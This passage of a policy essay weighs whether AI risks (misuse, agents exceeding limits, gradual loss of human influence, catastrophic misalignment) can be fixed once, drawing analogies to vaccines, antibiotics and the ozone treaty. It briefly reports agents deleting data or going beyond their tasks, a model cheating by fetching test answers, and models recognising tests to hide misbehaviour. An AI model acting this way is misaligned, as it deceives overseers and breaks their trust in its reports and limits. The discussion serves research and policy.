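The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this weakness is permanent. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that whether a request is harmful depends on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be honest marketing or part of a fraud, and the text alone may not show which. Refusing every such request would make a model useless to honest people, but accepting them would sometimes help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers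 and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

Several separate defences help for the same reason that a vaccine with several targets does. If three barriers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, though 10,000 attempts would still produce about ten successes. The barriers may not fail independently, because a determined attacker will look for one approach that defeats them all.

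In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the alternative of keeping powerful models out of most people's hands, and expect it to escalate. Freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so governments would have to restrict more and more research and software to keep dangerous abilities scarce. They would rather spend money on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They admit that many hospitals, schools and power grids are badly defended, and that the American government has been slow to help.

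Defences outside the model still need ongoing work, just as email filters need constant updating. But people still find email worth using, so a defence can be worthwhile even if it always needs updating. The approach is most convincing for harms that a society can absorb and learn from, such as fraud. It is less reassuring for an engineered epidemic, where a single successful attack could kill millions, though an attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment, and governments can watch for that.

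### Agents that exceed their limits

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Some agents take steps that nobody authorised. In some of the real sessions that Li and colleagues collected, agents went beyond their task or deleted data. Anthropic has found that Claude can cheat in research by fetching the correct answers to a test from a remote server.

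In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe several ways to keep agents under control. Developers can make an agent's activity visible to people, train it to refer risky decisions to a person, or have a simpler and more reliable AI check its work. But they warn that people will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish, which makes its work harder to follow and control.

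A developer can also pause training or decide not to release an agent. Like closing the American border to Mexican cattle, this reduces the danger while it lasts but is expensive. The developer therefore has a reason to resume as soon as new safeguards seem good enough.

Petrol makers could remove lead permanently because they had other ways to prevent engine knock, but AI developers have no comparable substitute for agents. Agents are useful because they find ways round obstacles, and this ability also makes them hard to confine. A more capable agent is likely to be better at this, so each replacement shares the dangerous property, as some substitutes for CFCs did. Safeguards may also improve, but nobody yet knows whether they will improve faster than agents' ability to get round them.

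### The gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies and governments even if every AI system followed its instructions, so better control of individual systems would not remove the danger. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, they argue, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI could do almost all work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to listen to voters.

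Remedies may move the weakness somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job. People then have an income, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If they also ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Each remedy makes sense but creates the next problem, which is very close to Ellul's argument. Kulveit and colleagues also propose legal limits on what AI may decide or own, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs firms, the more reason they have to avoid it, and a country that imposes one alone may fall behind its rivals.

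*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no single agent or defining event causes this risk. Policymakers therefore have nothing to ban in the way they banned lead in petrol.

Critics doubt several steps of this forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the claim that firms will profit from removing human control. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business, and predict that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which they describe as cautious, did well while its more reckless competitors Cruise and Uber failed.

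But Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where competition did not reward safety because harm was hard to trace to any one product. Harm from a slow loss of human influence would be similarly hard to trace, unlike harm from a car crash. Labour's steady share of income suggests that this loss had not gone far when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. They recommend tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major business decisions it makes, which would at least give early warning.

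### Sorting the five problems

The table gives a rough answer to each of the six questions. These answers are less certain than those for the earlier cases because all five problems are still developing.

| Question | Known misbehaviours | Recognition of tests | Misuse | Agents that exceed their limits | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target adapt? | New models may misbehave in new ways | Newer models seem better at it | Yes, attackers do | More capable agents may find new routes | Yes, firms and states get round limits |
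| Is there one cause that people can remove? | Sometimes, within one model | No | No | Only by giving up agents | No |
| Is success measurable? | On known tests | Not reliably | Against known attacks | If someone notices the breach | Partly |
| Does the substitute share the dangerous property? | It can | Yes, models may recognise new tests too | New filters have gaps too | Yes | Yes, if power moves to the state |
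| Does anyone gain by undoing the fix? | Hardly anyone | Developers who want good scores | Yes, attackers | Developers in a hurry | Yes, firms and states |
| Must it run for ever? | For every new model | While models keep improving | Yes | While people use agents | Yes |
| Likely type | Maintained success, if old methods keep working | Treadmill | Treadmill | Treadmill, unless safeguards improve faster than agents | Treadmill, if the forecast is right |
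| Closest earlier case | Pneumococcal vaccines | Tall chimneys on power stations | Antibiotics | Screwworm barrier | Farm yields in Brazil |

None of the five problems resembles smallpox. A known fault in a single model comes closest to a bounded success, because a developer can correct it once or end it by withdrawing the model.

The comparisons in the last row are only partly accurate. Manufacturers extend pneumococcal vaccines when new types spread, much as developers retrain models when new faults appear. But developers can give every user an identical copy of a corrected model, while doctors cannot give every patient identical immunity. Tall chimneys moved pollution away from the measuring instruments, and a model that recognises when it is being tested can similarly keep its misbehaviour out of the tests. Scientists could follow the sulphur downwind, however, whereas many conversations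 with AI are private. Bacteria adapt to successful antibiotics as attackers adapt to successful safeguards against misuse, though attackers can plan several steps ahead. AI agents need constant monitoring, as the screwworm barrier did, but unlike the flies, they may look for weak points.

The comparison with Brazil is the weakest. In Brazil, too, a more productive technology rewarded its users while the harm fell elsewhere, and the clearing of forest stopped only when the government acted. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would weaken citizens' ability to make a government act.

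### Is alignment a finite problem?

Some researchers think alignment is an engineering problem that people can finish solving. When Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI's Superalignment team in July 2023, they called the alignment of superhuman AI "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and aimed to solve its main technical challenges within four years. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, but Chen and colleagues have since carried out a small version of the plan.

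Other researchers expect each gain in capability to renew the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks how alignment can keep up when models improve faster and faster. Chen and colleagues' AI could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train, but they are concerned that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Fixes for those failures would take much longer to test, so alignment could progress more slowly than capability. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues, who warn that automated researchers are most dangerous on problems where people cannot judge the results.

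A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each generation of AI brings *a* new failures, and developers fix a share *f* of all the failures they face. If *B* failures were left over from the previous generation, the number left after this one is

(1 − *f*)(*B* + *a*).

If *f* is 80% and *a* stays at 10, the number left settles at 2.5. If *a* shrinks towards zero, so does the number left, and alignment is a finite problem. If *a* doubles with every generation, the number left eventually doubles each time too, even though developers still fix 80%. Success in fixing today's failures is evidence about *f*, but the dispute is mainly about *a*, which nobody can measure for models that don't exist yet.

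Narayanan and Kapoor reject the goal of guaranteeing that a future superintelligence will share human values, calling it "fuzzy and unrealistic". They want developers and users to keep making accidents less likely, as engineers do with other technologies. They would therefore be content with a maintained success, or even a treadmill that society can sustain. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that controlling AI without aligning it will not be enough. It also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about whether superintelligence is possible. The two disagreements are connected, because defences outside an AI system are much more likely to hold if the system is no cleverer than the people who designed them.

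### If the first failure is final

Bounded successes and treadmills both allow people to fail and try again. Mass vaccination left smallpox spreading in Java, so health workers changed their methods. When foam makers went back to CFC-11, inspectors closed their factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment may allow no second attempt. If a system is powerful enough to kill everyone and its developers have got its goals wrong, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Kulveit and colleagues think a slow loss of human influence could also become effectively irreversible, because people would lack the power to regain it.

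In that case, average harm and yearly effort are the wrong things to measure. What matters is the chance of never failing. If each generation of AI has a probability *q* of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through *n* generations is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 10%, the chance of never failing is 35% after ten generations and 12% after twenty. A constant risk might be tolerable if people could recover from each failure, but here it makes disaster almost certain eventually. If developers halve the risk with every generation, starting from 10%, the chance of never failing never drops below about 81%. Most of the remaining danger comes from the first few generations.

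One reply is that weaker systems will fail first and give people practice. Chen and colleagues, for example, caught their AI cheating and could suggest better ways to monitor it. Yudkowsky answers that the lessons may not carry over, because a system that cannot yet defeat its developers has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals, and loses that reason once it can. This resembles the problem of a system recognising when it is being tested, but it is more dangerous because people may not survive the first situation that differs from a test.

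Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The comparison shows why research is worthwhile, but astronomers could track the asteroid years before any possible impact, and observing it did not change its path.

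Doubt about whether the risk exists lowers the estimated probability of disaster, but not to zero. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that *q* is zero and a 10% chance that it is 10% should still put the probability of disaster within twenty generations at about 9%. Narayanan and Kapoor's call for resilience is also useful, since stronger defences and less concentrated power could allow recovery from some failures that would otherwise be final.

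Experience may not settle the argument. If the risk were 5% per generation, people would have a 36% chance of getting through twenty generations unharmed, and they could easily mistake that record for proof that the danger never existed.

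## Whether the ozone treaty is a model for AI

Under the Montreal Protocol, rival governments agreed to give up a profitable technology before it had done most of its damage. Some people who fear advanced AI hope to repeat this. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity*, a podcast with the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, asks what the treaty can teach about "uncontrollable AI". Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the treaty in September 1987, not the 198 countries that the podcast says came together in Montreal that year. The others joined over the following decades. An AI treaty could likewise start with the few countries that lead the field.

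Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, draws more specific lessons on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. She would legally require AI models to pass capability benchmarks before release. She would also make it expensive to stay outside a treaty, for example by limiting access to markets. Finally, she suggests that campaigners work through existing political networks, because trust and access to parliaments take years to build.

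Other papers would copy different parts of the treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international body for the most advanced AI research, with a moratorium everywhere else, and cites the shift from CFCs to "safer HFC technology". That example is imperfect, because governments later had to amend the treaty to cut HFCs too. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) makes a similar argument about cyber attacks, crediting the treaty's success to binding, measurable commitments, regular reviews, trade restrictions and money for poorer countries.

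### A measure that everyone accepts

Members of the ozone treaty report how many tonnes of each gas they make and use, and multiply each figure by the gas's ozone-depletion potential. A country that uses 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 has a total of 1,055 weighted tonnes, 1,000 from the CFC-12 and 55 from the HCFC-22. The sum is meaningful because a tonne of CFC-12 does about the same damage whoever releases it.

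The nearest AI equivalent to ozone-depleting chemicals is the computation used to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, would forbid training above a set amount. Inspectors could probably check this, because the largest training runs need buildings full of specialised chips. But computation is only one input, and the same amount produces a more capable model as methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After five years, a developer who obeys the cap could build a model that would originally have needed 32 times the permitted computation. Regulators would have to halve the cap every year to hold ability steady, and they would not know the right rate in advance.

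Schwab's benchmarks measure ability directly, but she concedes that they are hard to set while the systems change so fast. They also become less reliable if models can recognise tests.

Governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987 while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is too strict when it lists a clear scientific consensus among the conditions that made the treaty work. An AI treaty need not wait until everyone agrees on the danger. But both sides of the ozone argument accepted the same measurements and could expect more data to settle it. People who disagree about catastrophic AI risk have no comparable measurements, and a few years without a disaster would not resolve their disagreement.

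### Learning by trial

*Fixing the Climate* (2022), by Charles Sabel and David Victor, explains the treaty's success differently. According to the International Science Council's summary, negotiators began with only a "thin" consensus and wrote few detailed instructions. Chemical firms and local regulators experimented with replacements, regular monitoring helped them learn which ones worked, and governments adjusted the controls. Countries that missed their targets got help before they faced punishment. Victor says people have drawn "the wrong lessons" from Montreal by overlooking this process.

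Sabel and Victor wrote about climate change, but their argument suits AI in one respect, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on much more capable systems. A treaty could set a broad aim, let companies try different methods and require them to report what failed. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* recommends a similar design, a framework convention with a wide scope and some specific obligations.

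An AI treaty would need much more frequent reviews. The ozone treaty's members review its controls at least every four years. On that schedule, a panel that started work when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 could have waited until November 2026 to deliver its first report.

Learning by trial also requires errors that people can survive. When foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11, their extra emissions each year were only about a quarter of one per cent of what the air already held, so the years scientists took to notice mattered little. Ozone loss depends on the world's total emissions, so a treaty can work despite a few cheats if nearly everyone complies. Much AI-assisted fraud is similar. But if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, 95% compliance might give no protection. A ban on such systems would be more like smallpox eradication, which one infected country could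 have undone.

### The incentive to stay out

The treaty's members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it. A simple model shows when such a threat works. Let *s* be the members' share of world trade in the restricted goods, *T* the cost to a country of losing all that trade, and *g* what it gains by staying out. Joining pays if

*sT* > *g*.

If *T* is 10 and *g* is 3, a country is better off joining once members control more than 30% of the trade. Each new member raises that share, *s*, which gives the next country more reason to join. But if *g* is 12, a country is better off staying out even when every other country has joined.

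For CFCs, *g* was small because the replacements cost only somewhat more. For advanced AI, it could include a military lead or decades of faster growth. Governments can avoid strict regulation even when they don't expect gains that large. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* observes that most states are wary of regulating AI too hard in case innovation moves elsewhere.

Supporters of the analogy can point to the small number of producers in both industries. Only 15 companies made ozone-depleting substances when the ozone hole first caused concern, according to Stimson, and only a handful now build the most capable AI models. However, CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. CFC users also had to buy more when they ran out, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open model can copy it without limit, even after its developer stops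 work.

Advanced chips are harder to copy, and the United States already restricts their sale to China. On 16 November 2026 it added rules on remote access to certain chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. These rules show that governments can deny others hardware that AI needs. But they protect an American lead, and China cannot get them lifted by accepting limits on its own AI, whereas a country could end the ozone treaty's trade restrictions on CFCs by joining the treaty.

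Money helped bring in countries that at first had little to gain. Contributions to the treaty's Multilateral Fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, Stimson reports, and donors and recipients each hold seven seats on the fund's governing committee, so neither group can outvote the other. An AI fund could cover switching costs only if a substitute existed. Otherwise, it would have to compensate countries for going without, or give them access to models that others controlled. India worried about that kind of technological dependence during the ozone talks.

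The ozone treaty gave poorer countries extra time to comply rather than exempting them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no binding emission limits for China, and American politicians used this as a reason to reject it. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) argues that AI summits should learn from the record of climate talks. An AI agreement that exempted a leading AI power would invite the same reaction.

### Is there a substitute for advanced AI?

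Chemists found gases that could keep food cold in refrigerators without releasing chlorine. An AI treaty would be much easier to negotiate if engineers could similarly separate the useful parts of AI from the dangerous ones. Several researchers have proposed designs that might do this.

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised services could do what people want from a superintelligence, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an existing specialised system. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but take no actions. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposed the tightest restrictions for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy.

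| Substitute | What users would keep | What they would give up | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | Protein structures, translation, weather forecasts | One assistant that can handle unfamiliar work | Misuse within a speciality, such as designing toxins |
| Systems that answer but don't act | Advice, predictions, scientific hypotheses | Long tasks done without supervision | People can act on bad or harmful answers, or connect the system to tools |
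| General agents below a fixed level of ability | Much of today's office work and programming help | Further gains, including automated research | Regulators may set the level too high |

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, gave the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that only advises has to wait for a person to read and carry out its advice, so a company that lets its AI act will usually work faster and at lower cost. An adviser is also easy to turn into an agent, because a short program can carry out each answer, report the result and prompt the system for the next step. Converting an isobutane refrigerator to CFCs is harder and more expensive, and hardly anyone would want to do it.

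Bengio's design addresses part of this objection, because the same system could check an agent's proposed actions and block dangerous ones. But people would still be using agents, with the system as a safeguard.

The ozone treaty became weaker when users disputed whether a substitute was good enough. Farmers sterilised soil with methyl bromide, a poisonous gas. Rich countries were due to end most uses by 2005, but the rules allowed exemptions where there was no feasible alternative and a ban would cause "significant market disruption". American strawberry growers obtained exemptions for more than a decade. AI companies could argue far more convincingly than strawberry growers did that a ban would disrupt markets.

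Specialised systems could probably replace general ones for many present uses, with some loss of convenience. But companies are competing to build AI that can do research or run a business with little help, and nobody has shown that a safer design can do that. If no safer design can, countries joining a treaty would have to forgo those benefits and trust their rivals to do the same.

### The agreements of 2026

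In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps require competitors to act together, and the ozone treaty solved that problem for chemical firms by binding them all.

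Later that month President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

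CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, and will "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the same day. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing. A company that misses one of these dates breaks no law, whereas CFC makers had to meet limits set by governments.

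*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

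In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most US-China relations would allow.

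Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a vaguer account, saying that Xi said AI should remain under human control. Neither account mentions a way to check compliance. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new chip restrictions to test the détente.

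None of these agreements limits what anyone may build. The ozone agreement most like the dialogue is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to cooperate on research and future rules but did not require them to cut CFCs. Two years later they signed the Montreal Protocol. However, the Vienna negotiators already had a specific group of chemicals in mind, and there were companies that could make replacements.

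### Precedent or exception?

On a hopeful reading, the ozone treaty shows that governments can act early and together when they choose to. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted limits on CFCs despite the Cold War, without having to trust each other on anything else. American officials drafted the HFC amendment years before governments were ready to adopt it, and Chatham House suggests preparing AI agreements in the same way, so that negotiators have a text when political opinion shifts. It also argues that breaking the present deadlock will probably take a significant disruption. The ozone hole was an unusual disruption because it alarmed the public while most of the damage was still avoidable. An AI disaster large enough to have the same effect might come too late to prevent most of the harm.

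*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a precedent for each article, says these precedents show that governments can carry out such a plan, but not that the plan will work. They show even that much only if governments face similar incentives with AI. Governments could copy the ozone treaty's reviews, reporting rules and trade measures into an AI treaty, but they accepted them in the 1980s partly because giving up CFCs was cheap.

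*The AI Risk Spectrum* is right that AI is a harder case, because development is faster and competition more immediate. The two cases would be much more alike if someone built a safer system that could do most of what general agents do. American CFC producers came to support international limits when they had replacements to sell, and an AI company with a safer design that its competitors lacked would have the same reason to support a ban.
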